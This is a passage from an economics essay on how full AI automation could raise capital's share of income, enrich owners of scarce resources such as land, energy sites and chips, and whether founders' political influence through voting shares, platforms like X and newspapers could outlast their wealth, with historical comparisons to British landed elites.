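| 0.92 | 0.67 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
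| 2 | 10 | 87% |
| Infinite | 100 | 98.5% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, the return on each unit of capital falls more than a hundredfold relative to wages, so capital's share shrinks even though there is a hundred times as much of it. If the elasticity is above one, the return falls by less than that and capital's share grows. Past estimates are mostly below one. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrialised countries, the values used in the table. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which also concludes that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

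Full automation would raise the elasticity. If a machine could do every task a worker does, firms would use whichever was cheaper, and σ would be infinite. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a human can, this way and assumes that robots soon take over physical work too. Trammell and Patel's argument requires only an elasticity above one. They define full automation as abundant capital and machines that can produce every good and service or a close substitute for it. Their definition allows for some people still preferring human musicians or waiters, as long as those people don't spend a growing share of their income on them as everything else becomes cheap. The elasticity depends on what customers want as well as on what machines can do.

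Whether labour's share of income falls to zero could depend on a single task that machines cannot do. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), computers can do all economically valuable work, and labour's share converges to zero. Wages do not fall to zero, but approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, while total output keeps growing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies this model so that output is A × C^(1−β) × P^β, where C is cognitive work and P is physical work. If computing power grows without limit but one essential physical task still requires people, labour's share settles at β. With β at 0.2, workers would keep 20 percent of income however many computers there were.

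### Why patient investors would pull ahead

A higher capital share makes incomes more unequal because people own very different amounts of capital. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to go higher, because poorer Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which would contribute little to an automated economy.

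Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families each have $1 billion and earn 10 percent a year on it. One reinvests everything and the other spends half of its income. After 50 years the first has $117 billion and the second about $11 billion. In the past, such saving by many rich families would have limited the divergence by pushing down returns and pushing up wages, but it would not have this effect under full automation.

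Attitudes to risk would also affect who holds the wealth. Trammell and Patel expect it to end up mostly with investors who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For a repeated bet with a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it, the rule is to stake 20 percent of one's wealth each time. Staking everything gives a higher expected gain on each bet but almost certainly leads to eventual ruin, while staking very little makes wealth grow more slowly than it would under the rule.

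Rich investors also have access to better opportunities. Ordinary savers can rarely buy shares in private firms, which held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. New entrepreneurs regularly overtake people with older fortunes. Trammell and Patel think this would stop once AI systems did the work of founding companies, because the owners of those systems would collect the gains.

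### How far the capital share could rise

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but disputes the last step of the argument, in which the share reaches 100 percent. He says this requires much stronger assumptions than a rise to 70 or 80 percent. Unless machines and workers are perfect substitutes, reaching 100 percent requires capital to grow without limit relative to labour. Investors will keep adding capital only if the next machine always earns enough to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting.

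The production function shows how this could fail. Suppose that the elasticity σ is 2, and that capital initially receives 40 percent of income and earns 15 percent a year before depreciation. As capital accumulates with unchanged technology, its return falls towards a floor of 15 × 0.4^(1/(σ − 1)), or 6 percent. If depreciation is 5 percent and savers require a 3 percent return after depreciation, they stop adding capital when the return before depreciation falls to 8 percent. By then, there is about 20 times as much capital per worker as at the start, and capital receives 75 percent of income.

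This limit depends heavily on the numbers. If productivity rose by just over a third, the floor would exceed 8 percent and accumulation could continue indefinitely. Albrecht replies that rapid progress also makes equipment obsolete. He considers depreciation of 30 percent a year plausible for the most advanced AI hardware. That raises the required return to 33 percent, and productivity in the example would have to increase 5.5 times to exceed it. But a chip loses value largely because a new one does the same work for less, which also makes the chip cheaper to replace. Buildings and power lines also lose value much more slowly than chips.

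The dispute matters more for the distant future of workers than for owners' wealth. Even in Albrecht's limited case, capital's share of income would nearly double, from 40 to 75 percent, in a larger economy, so owners in general would gain a great deal.

Other critics question whether today's owners would still collect the income. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to an earlier essay with a similar argument, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that AI might kill everyone, governments might tax large fortunes until they shrank, or ordinary property relations might lose their meaning. Fortunes could also shrink as owners divided them among many children, though he doubts this would matter much, since some owners would not divide theirs. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, written after Trammell and Patel's essay, he calls rule by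 a few rich owners a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between human extinction and abundance for everyone. He is judging how likely the scenario is, but he does not give an estimate or identify a mistake in the economics.

A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay objects that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems would understand better than human investors do. On this view, the human share of capital would fall towards zero, and the rich would lose their position along with everyone else. Trammell and Patel assume instead that AI systems remain property and invest on their owners' behalf. Their conclusion about which people receive capital's income depends on that assumption, though their conclusion about capital's share of total income could hold without it.

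### Higher wages with a lower labour share

A rising capital share does not have to make workers poorer. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60 to 50 percent, wages still rise as long as output per worker grows by more than 20 percent.

Autor and Kausik argue that the shift to capital has already happened. The American labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and they estimate that its decline since 1954 accounts for about 16 percent of the growth in real wages up to 2019. They calculate that a 1 percent automation-driven reduction in the share raises the average American wage by 2.4 percent. But their formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the result depends on the unit used to measure capital, and switching from dollars to thousands of dollars could even reverse its sign. The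 result also assumes competitive markets, and Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall if the labour share declines because firms have gained market power.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In its model, AI reduces labour's share of income at any elasticity above one, but reduces wages only above a much higher value, outside the range of existing estimates. Between the two thresholds, wages rise but output grows faster, so workers earn more than before while owners gain relative to them.

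### Why owners' income and wealth could move apart

An owner's income and wealth can move in opposite directions if automation raises the return on new investment. Suppose a share pays $5 a year and investors require a 5 percent return, so it is worth $100. Automation then quadruples the payment to $20, but new robot factories earn 25 percent. Investors now require the same return from the share, so its price falls to $80. Trammell and Patel accept that stock prices might fall in this way while dividends rise.

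An owner in this position would have less wealth on paper but four times as much income to spend each year on campaigns, newspapers or anything else. If the owner kept their political influence, power would seem to have outlasted wealth, even though the income paying for that influence had grown. A fall in share prices is evidence of the loss described in the four-step argument only when it reflects lower expected profits, as it would if cheap imitation eroded a software company's rents.

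### Ricardian rent

Owners of different kinds of capital would not gain equally. If robots can build more robots, competition should push the price of a robot towards the cost of building one. But some resources, such as river valleys suited to dams, are in fixed supply. The economist David Ricardo explained in the early nineteenth century why growth enriches the owners of such resources. Farmers use the most fertile land first. As demand for grain grows, they must also farm worse land, and the price of grain rises until it covers the cost of growing it there. Owners of better land, where grain costs less to grow, collect the difference, which economists call Ricardian rent.

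The same reasoning applies to electricity for data centres. Suppose the best site can generate power for $30 per megawatt-hour and the next best for $50. Once buyers need both, the price is $50 and the owner of the best site earns a rent of $20 per megawatt-hour. If demand grows until buyers also need a site that generates power for $80, the price rises to $80. The rent on the best site then rises to $50 without its owner doing anything, and the second site, which earned no rent before, earns $30.

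Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive around 5 percent of world income. Suppose the other 95 percent goes to capital that people can reproduce, and that this capital grows a hundredfold while land and minerals stay fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the resource share rises from 5 to 84 percent. If it is 2, the share falls to 0.5 percent. The share going to reproducible capital then depends on how well machines can replace land and minerals, for example by drawing more power from each acre or extracting metal from poorer ore, much as labour's share depended on how well machines could replace workers.

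The historical record supports the higher value, or at least suggests that inventions have tended to save on resources. The resource share was much larger in the distant past, and Trammell and Patel see few signs that it is recovering. They think it may stay low for a long time and expect it to rise towards 100 percent only near technological maturity, when solar panels and robot factories fill the available space. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* goes further and describes growth that fixed inputs do not limit at all, but it assumes that every input is reproducible.

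Cheaper production also does not automatically leave people with more money to spend on land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a fixed asset and one other good. The total rent on the fixed asset is

rent = (β/γ)(M − qX)

where M is the economy's stock of the other good, qX is the amount of it that goes into making the automated good, and β and γ measure how much people value the fixed asset and the other good. With M at 100 and β equal to γ, a fall in qX from 40 to 10 raises the rent from 60 to 90. If the automated good becomes so cheap that people buy vastly more of it and qX rises to 70, the rent falls to 30. The paper is a theoretical preprint whose derivations relied extensively on AI tools, but the formula follows directly from its assumptions. It identifies the thing to watch, which is total spending on automated goods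 rather than their price.

"Land" also covers assets with very different prospects. According to Trammell and Patel, the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less in an automated economy. City landlords might lose while the owners of remote land with good sunlight gain. Alexander expects that if humanity's population grows and spreads through space, anything with a fixed supply will become much more valuable, including land on Earth and authentic works of art.

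### Chips in 2026

Companies can make more chips, but they cannot expand production quickly, so chip sellers can earn something similar to Ricardian rent for a time. The American chip designer Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. At that rate, customers were spending about $430 billion a year on Nvidia's data-centre products, excluding most of the cost of buildings and electricity.

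According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents for every dollar of sales. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so it charged almost four times what its products cost to supply, before research and overheads. Sales had roughly doubled in a year and profits had grown about as fast, so there was little sign yet that rivals were forcing prices down.

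The late-nineteenth-century economist Alfred Marshall called this kind of income quasi-rent, because it lasts only until supply catches up. Similarly, in Song's model, computing power earns rent only while computing capacity limits what people can consume. If better technology makes a fixed stock of computers go further than people need, the rent disappears. High chip profits in 2026 are consistent with such a limit, but do not show how long it will last. They may also reflect market power, which would remain even if chips were plentiful.

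Nvidia is also vulnerable because much of what it sells is expertise. It designs chips and pays other companies to make them. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander calls Nvidia's shares a good bet for the early stages of advanced AI, but notes that a superintelligence could replace the company's purely intellectual work. Investors would then want physical capital. An AI system that could design an equally good chip would threaten Nvidia much as AI coding tools threaten software firms, and the profits might go to chip factories, power suppliers or customers.

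Some of the scarcest assets belong to people who already have political power. American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states, which Trammell and Patel attribute to the region's oil rather than its workforce. If income moved from a software founder in California to a Gulf government, it would enrich rulers whose authority never depended on owning software.

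### Whether today's owners would buy the scarce assets first

Owners of information-based firms could try to protect themselves by selling their shares and buying energy sites, factories or land, but prices change when expectations do. Suppose a founder holds $10 billion of shares in a software company, and investors come to believe that cheap imitation will destroy most of its profits. By the time the founder agrees with them, the stake may be worth $2 billion, and the price of good energy sites may already have doubled. Anyone who buys after that pays a price that already includes the expected rent. The largest gains go to whoever owned the scarce assets before investors recognised their value.

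Software share prices recovered most of their early losses during 2026, which gave founders another chance to diversify at a good price. But founders usually control their companies through shares with extra votes. Selling those shares may protect wealth that would otherwise remain at risk, while giving up control of the company and the political influence that comes with it.

Companies can also change what they own. A large technology company can use its software profits to build data centres, so its shareholders come to own computing power without trading anything. This protects them less if most of the money goes into chips, which depreciate quickly. If chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, $100 billion of them is worth about $17 billion after five years. Land, buildings and long-term rights to electricity keep their value better, but landowners and power companies already hold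 these assets.

The founders of successful AI companies might form a new group of very rich owners, though earlier technologies give reason to doubt it. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profits from a new technology have usually gone to the owners of things that complement it. Railways enriched the people who used them to sell goods more than the people who built them. Alexander cites IBM and Yahoo, which did not get rich from the computer and internet revolutions.

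Foreign ownership could also affect who gains. Bayraktar's model separates the ordinary return on capital from the extra rents that automation creates, and foreigners can own part of those rents. A country's rich households might own plenty of ordinary capital and still miss most of the gain if foreigners owned the most profitable machines.

Most very rich people, however, do not need good timing, because their holdings are already diversified. They would probably remain rich, and in Trammell and Patel's scenario they would become far richer. The owners most likely to drop out of the very rich are founders and early employees who keep nearly all their wealth in one information-based firm. This small group includes some of the people with the most personal control over software and media that millions use.

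## Why owners' influence could outlast their wealth

If a company lost most of its value, its founder's remaining political influence would depend on where that influence came from. Money for donations eventually runs out, but a founder's votes in the company do not change when the share price falls. Personal contacts, favourable laws, an audience's attention and a government's dependence on the company last longer than donation money but are less durable than votes.

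### Donations, lobbying and personal contacts

Donations depend most directly on wealth. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $40 million in the 2022 American midterm elections. FTX filed for bankruptcy three days after the vote, and politicians hurried to return his money or pass it on to charity. His case is extreme because prosecutors soon charged him with fraud, which would have ended his influence even if he had still been rich.

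Lobbying costs large companies so little that they can keep it up long after their profits start to fall. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives its operating income for 2025 as $83.28 billion. If that fell by 80 percent, the same lobbying would still take only about 0.15 percent of what was left. A smaller company that was losing money would probably have to cut back.

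Owners who lose their fortunes can also keep their personal contacts in government, though they will find it harder to make new ones. These contacts lose value when officials leave office. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for an American senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left. Companies also acquire contacts by recruiting people who already have them. Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, is a former American ambassador to Germany.

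### Votes inside the company

Meta's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on an investor network's website, puts his holding at 61 percent of the votes and roughly 13 percent of the shares. The attendance figures that Meta (2026) reported for its annual meeting in May imply about the same percentage of the votes and 13.5 percent of the shares.

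Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) valued Meta at $1.5 trillion shortly before the meeting. The table shows what would happen to Zuckerberg's position if Meta lost 80 percent of that value.

| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Meta | $1.5 trillion | $300 billion |
| Value of Zuckerberg's stake | about $200 billion | about $40 billion |
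| Zuckerberg's share of the votes | 61% | 61% |
| Most he could raise by selling shares without losing his majority | about $66 billion | about $13 billion |

The last row follows from the voting rules. Class B shares generally convert to Class A shares when their owner sells them. If one person owns all the Class B shares, and these are a fraction f of all shares, that person has 10f votes for every 1 − f held by others. That is a majority if f is more than 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. Zuckerberg could sell about a third of his shares and still outvote everyone else, but the sale would bring in only a fifth as much money after the fall as before it.

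Other shareholders can do little about this. *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), by investors who want Meta to report on antisemitism and other hate on its platforms, calculates that a proposal they made in 2025 won more than 46 percent of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg. The proposal would have failed even if every shareholder except Zuckerberg had supported it. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* asks the board to phase out the extra votes, preferably within seven years. Meta's board opposes the change, arguing that the current structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

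A founder whose shares carry extra votes can keep control of a company when its share price falls, but may lose control if the company runs out of money. It may then have to sell new shares to investors who want a say in how it is run, and in a bankruptcy the creditors usually take over. Until the founder loses control, he or she decides what the company lobbies for and how it treats political content.

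Control of a company is also politically useful only while people use its products. Meta's apps averaged 3.58 billion daily users in December 2025. In the earlier example of entry, a company lost 95 percent of its value but kept all its customers. Its founder would be much poorer but would have as large an audience as before. If the users moved to a rival instead, the founder's control of the company would have very little political value.

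### Laws and the state's dependence

A favourable law usually stays in force until a majority agrees to repeal it, so its beneficiaries do not have to keep spending money to preserve it. Section 230, an American law of 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Early internet companies such as AOL and Prodigy wanted this protection. They have since faded, and the law now protects Meta and its competitors. The law is a lasting effect of the early companies' influence, but it gives their former owners no say over new laws.

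A government can still depend on a company after its profits are gone, but it often protects the service without protecting the owners. In 2009 the American government rescued the carmaker General Motors, partly because so many jobs depended on it. The old shareholders lost almost everything, while the government pushed out the chief executive and took a majority stake in the new company. Owners benefit from this dependence only if the state cannot get the service without them, for example because they control the code or key staff would leave with them.

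Cheap imitation would weaken this kind of influence too, because a government could commission an equivalent program and stop relying on its supplier. Where switching is still difficult, the supplier can usually charge a high price, which keeps its owners rich. Dependence could outlast these rents only if something, such as a price regulator or a long fixed-price contract, stopped an irreplaceable supplier from charging what the service is worth. Some suppliers could plausibly be in this position, but that is a much narrower claim than the general one that governments depend on technology companies.

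### Whether losing owners would spend more on politics

Owners whose position is weakening might respond by trying harder to influence politics. Acemoglu and Robinson developed the best-known model of this response in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) to explain why democratic reforms often leave economic arrangements much as they were. After the American Civil War, for example, former slaves gained the vote, but Southern landowners kept wages low and labour under their control for generations, partly through intimidation and violence.

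The model has a small elite and a much larger number of citizens. In each period, the more powerful group sets that period's economic rules and decides whether the next period will be democratic. The elite's power comes from spending on things like lobbying and bribery. Citizens could spend too, but each has too little to gain from it. Citizens' power comes from organising, which varies unpredictably in how well it succeeds, and from an additional advantage, η, that they have only in a democracy.

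Suppose the elite has M members, each spends θ, and each dollar buys φ units of power. The chance that the elite prevails in a democracy is then

p = F(φMθ − η)

where F(x) is the probability that the citizens' organising power is no greater than x. Without democracy, η drops out. Each member keeps spending until another dollar would bring in only a dollar's worth of expected benefit. The benefit of winning is the same under both systems, so the elite spends whatever makes φMθ − η in a democracy equal to φMθ without one. Each member's spending has to rise by η/(φM).

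If an elite has 100 members, each million dollars buys one unit of power, and democracy gives citizens an advantage of 200 units, then each member spends $2 million more per period in a democracy, and the elite's chance of winning stays the same. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. It holds only if money buys as much influence in a democracy as it did before. If money buys less, the elite makes up only part of its loss. If the citizens' advantage is large enough, the elite may stop spending, and democracy can become permanent.

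In a further version, overthrowing a democracy is harder than influencing its economic policy. Democracy then often survives, but the elite gets the economic rules it wants even more often than it would without democracy, because it spends so much more. Acemoglu and Robinson call this a captured democracy. However, the winners in their model choose economic rules again each period, so the elite keeps a favourable rule only by continuing to pay. An owner who ran out of money would lose that rule sooner in the model than in a real legislature, where repealing a law takes time and effort.

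The elite in this model loses formal power but keeps its money. Its members can spend any amount, and each extra dollar costs them the same however much they have already spent. Acemoglu and Robinson mention that there would be a link between inequality and politics if an extra dollar mattered less to the rich, but they do not pursue it. The result therefore does not apply directly to owners who lack money.

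Owners who lose wealth to AI may still want to influence politics, even if they have less money to do it with. In the model, the elite spends more when it has more to gain from favourable rules. For example, the software company's value fell from $2 billion to $100 million once AI made it cheap to imitate. A licensing rule that restored the old cost of entry would now be worth $1.9 billion to its owners, who had no need for one before AI.

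Suppose spending x million dollars gives the owners a 1 − e^(−x/50) chance of getting the rule. They would profit most by spending 50 × ln(1,900/50), or about $182 million, which gives a 97 percent chance. But that is more than the company is worth. If the owners can raise only $20 million, their chance is 33 percent. Outside investors might supply the rest, since the expected gain is far larger than the cost, but they would want a share of the company or a say in its lobbying, so some of the influence would pass to them.

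In the model, an elite is also less likely to get its way when it has more members, because each member gains less when the group wins. If AI enabled dozens of new companies to enter a market, each would have less reason to pay for the industry's lobbying. A few large incumbents fighting to keep newcomers out would be better organised.

### Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter, a social network popular with politicians and journalists, for $44 billion in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Banks lent about $13 billion towards the purchase. Many advertisers left, and a year after the purchase the company granted employees shares at a price that valued it at about $19 billion. By August 2024 the investment company Fidelity had marked down the value of its small stake by almost 80 percent.

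Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured X's influence on political opinions in the summer of 2023, when the company had probably lost more than half its value. Users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which selected and ordered posts, including some from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 participants answered questions about their political views.

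The table gives results for people who were using the chronological feed before the experiment.

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
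| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Overall, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. That shift is small for one person but could matter across millions of users. Switching did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

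Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues plausibly suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they keep seeing after they turn it off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, a platform can affect what people read even after it stops selecting posts for them.

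The experiment did not compare different owners, so it does not establish how much of this influence was Musk's. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before he bought Twitter. The results also concern opinions, and a change in opinion is still far from a change in the law. But shaping what the public wants is one of the three faces of power that Gilens and Page distinguish, and X could still do it even if its value fell sharply.

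Musk could afford to wait for X to recover because he was also a major owner of Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Interest on the purchase debt was more than $1 billion a year, and an owner without other wealth might have lost the company to the banks. In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X with shares in a deal that valued X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt. SpaceX then bought xAI in early 2026. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, SpaceX's stock market listing could help make Musk the world's first trillionaire.

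X kept its political influence after losing most of its value, but its owner, Elon Musk, did not become poor. The mergers also gave X's investors shares in more valuable companies, which closed part of the gap between the platform's influence and its market value. Musk controlled both sides of the first merger and set its terms, so the $33 billion price is weaker evidence of a recovery than the same price from an outside buyer would have been.

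### Newspapers

American newspapers' advertising income fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2020, as advertisers moved to the internet. The New York Times Company bought the *Boston Globe* for $1.1 billion in 1993 and sold it for $70 million in 2013 to John Henry, an investor who also owned the Boston Red Sox. That year Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the *Washington Post* from the Graham family's company for $250 million.

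The Grahams, like Zuckerberg, held shares with special voting rights, so they kept control of the newspaper when advertising collapsed, but they sold it anyway. Donald Graham, who ran the company, explained that the newspaper's revenue had fallen for seven years in a row and that its innovations had not made up for the loss. The family could probably have kept the paper going for some time, but only by shrinking it. Their voting control outlasted the newspaper's profits by several years and ended because they did not want to keep paying for it.

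Jeff Bezos had enough money from Amazon to cover The Washington Post's losses. Even when it was losing money, the newspaper gave him influence, or at least the power to decide what it published. In October 2024 he stopped it from endorsing a presidential candidate, and more than 200,000 subscribers cancelled within days. Readers can punish an owner for using a newspaper politically, but lost subscriptions matter much less to an owner who does not depend on them for income.

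The newspapers are a more discouraging example than X for a founder who has lost everything. They kept their political influence after losing advertising and profits, but that influence passed to new owners who were very rich. Low prices may even have made influence easier to buy. Someone with a fortune from another industry could buy a famous national newspaper for $250 million, when it would probably have cost far more a decade earlier.

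### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors have put large sums into the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen also sits on Meta's board. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, an example of how a founder can use shareholder votes to direct company money into politics.

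The congressional elections take place on 3 November 2026, so the main results are not yet known. Primary victories alone are weak evidence of a committee's influence, because committees often support candidates who were likely to win anyway. Victories in November may be just as hard to interpret. In 2024 Fairshake, a committee with funding from cryptocurrency companies, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, but the Democratic presidential candidate lost Ohio by a much larger margin.

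This spending comes mostly from people and companies whose wealth has been growing, so even a clear success would be evidence that wealth still buys power. Evidence that influence outlasts wealth would have to come from donors who kept getting their way after their companies lost value. AI money also funds both sides of the argument over regulation, so one group of owners could win when another loses.

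### Whether owners would use their influence to become rich again

Owners who keep political influence after losing money could use it to obtain policies that restore their wealth. If they succeed, wealth and power separate only temporarily. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models owners who decide whether to do this, although they lose wealth for a reason other than cheap imitation.

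In Saint-Paul's model, people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities and moving on to luxuries until their money runs out. One owner controls the mass production of each good. Mass production costs less per unit than traditional production, but it needs a fixed number of skilled staff no matter how much the factory sells. The owner charges the same price as traditional producers would and keeps the difference. Mass production is therefore profitable only if enough people can afford the good, and the makers of luxuries rely on skilled workers as customers.

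AI can replace all of an owner's skilled staff. Each owner gains from the lower costs, but when every owner uses AI, the skilled middle class disappears. Businesses then lose their customers if they make luxuries, but not if they make necessities.

Suppose, for example, that every good sells for 10 and costs 5 to mass-produce, not counting skilled staff. Half of all workers are unskilled and earn 100, so each buys ten goods. The other half are skilled, earn 140 and buy fourteen each. The skilled staff cost each owner 1.43 per worker in the economy. If AI replaces the skilled staff, everyone earns 100 and buys only the first ten goods.

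The government could tax profits and share the revenue equally as a basic income. With a tax rate of t, each worker can afford 100/(10 − 5t) goods. Workers spend the basic income on more goods, which creates more profit to tax and raises the basic income again. At a tax rate of one third, each worker receives 20, which is enough for two more goods. The table compares each owner's profit, per worker in the economy, under three policies.

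| Good | No AI | AI without a basic income | AI with a one-third profit tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of goods 1 to 10 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| Each of goods 11 and 12 | 1.07 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Each of goods 13 and 14 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
| All owners together | 40 | 50 | 40 |

Saint-Paul first considers a single owner who decides policy. The maker of a necessity would allow AI and choose no tax. The maker of good 12 would also allow AI, but would choose a tax of exactly one third, which is just enough for workers to afford good 12. This owner would rather pay the tax and earn a profit of 3.33 than go without AI and earn 1.07. An owner would want to block AI only if the government could not collect enough tax. If the highest possible rate were 20 percent, workers could afford only about eleven goods, and the maker of good 12 would want to block AI to preserve skilled jobs.

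The outcome changes if owners compete by offering money to a politician who cares only about money. The policy that produces the highest total profits then wins, because the owners who gain from it can outbid the others. Without a tax, AI raises the profits of the ten necessity makers by 14.3 in total and costs the four luxury makers 4.3, so AI goes ahead. If owners can also lobby over the tax rate, they drive it to zero, and workers receive no basic income. But if owners expect public pressure to force a tax of more than one third, they profit more as a group by blocking AI.

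Saint-Paul also considers owners who value staying in business, apart from the profit they make. In the example, blocking AI keeps fourteen businesses open, while AI without a basic income leaves ten. If each owner values staying in business at more than 2.5, the luxury makers will pay enough to keep AI out. Among other reasons, an owner might value staying in business for the political influence that comes with running a well-known company.

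Wealth and power do not stay apart for long in either version of the model. In the first, a single owner decides policy and keeps that power even without profits. The owner uses it to win back customers, and with them wealth, whenever taxes or a ban on AI would work. In the lobbying version, Saint-Paul assumes that only owners with profits can lobby. The luxury makers can oppose AI while they are still profitable, but they lose their influence once they lose their customers.

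Saint-Paul's model assumes that rivals cannot use AI to enter an owner's market with cheap imitations. If they could, competition would push prices down, and a basic income would not restore the owner's margin however much customers had to spend. Owners could still turn their influence back into wealth, but only through policies that keep rivals out, such as licensing rules, stronger copyright or limits on open-weight models.

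Some AI owners have proposed ways to share the gains. Axios reports that Musk wants the federal government to pay everyone a "universal high income", while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favours giving people access to computing power. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour. Altman's idea would increase demand for AI companies' services if governments paid them for the computing, much as a basic income gives Saint-Paul's luxury makers more customers.

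The reason AI leaders give most openly for supporting higher taxes on AI wealth is fear of a political backlash. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told billionaires that if they did not support a good version of these taxes, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob." These proposals come from people who are getting richer, so they show owners trying to protect their wealth before they lose it.

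Influence could fail to restore a founder's wealth if it doesn't extend to the countries or issues that affect the founder's business. A founder might persuade one government to restrict imitation, but customers could still use an open-weight model from another country. Or the founder's large audience might listen to them about immigration or war but not care about software licensing. The founder could then remain politically important without recovering the lost fortune, as long as somebody still paid to keep the platform running.

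## What happened to landed elites when land lost its value

Landowners offer the best historical test of how long an elite's political influence survives a lasting collapse in its wealth, since the owners of information-based firms have not yet suffered one. For centuries the families who owned most of Europe's land also governed it. From the 1870s, cheap grain from overseas reduced the value of much of that land. In the American South, the abolition of slavery had already destroyed much of the planters' wealth. Some of these elites remained powerful for decades, while others lost their land and their power within a few years.

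### Britain

In the 1870s some 7,500 families owned four fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). Until 1846 the Corn Laws protected landowners' rents by restricting imports of wheat and other grain. A Parliament full of landowners then repealed the laws, under pressure from manufacturers, bad harvests and the Irish famine. *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, by Irwin and Chepeliev, uses a model of the British economy to estimate that the repeal itself reduced landowners' income by only about 3 to 5 percent.

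The larger loss came once railways had reached the American prairies and steamships had made Atlantic crossings cheap. Wheat was about 37 percent cheaper relative to products such as meat, milk and wool between 1871 and 1901 than between 1815 and 1846. Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024), in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade*, measured the effect on more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales by comparing those whose soil and climate suited wheat with those better suited to grass. Property values in the two groups had followed similar trends before the repeal of the Corn Laws, but by 1901 they had fallen by 24 percent in the wheat parishes relative to the rest.

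Some landowners gained when grain became cheaper. In Heblich and colleagues' model, cheaper grain reduced rents by 10 percent in the best wheat areas but raised them by 10 percent in the worst, because farmers switched to livestock and workers moved away from the wheat areas. Landowners in the east of England could therefore lose income while some in the west grew richer.

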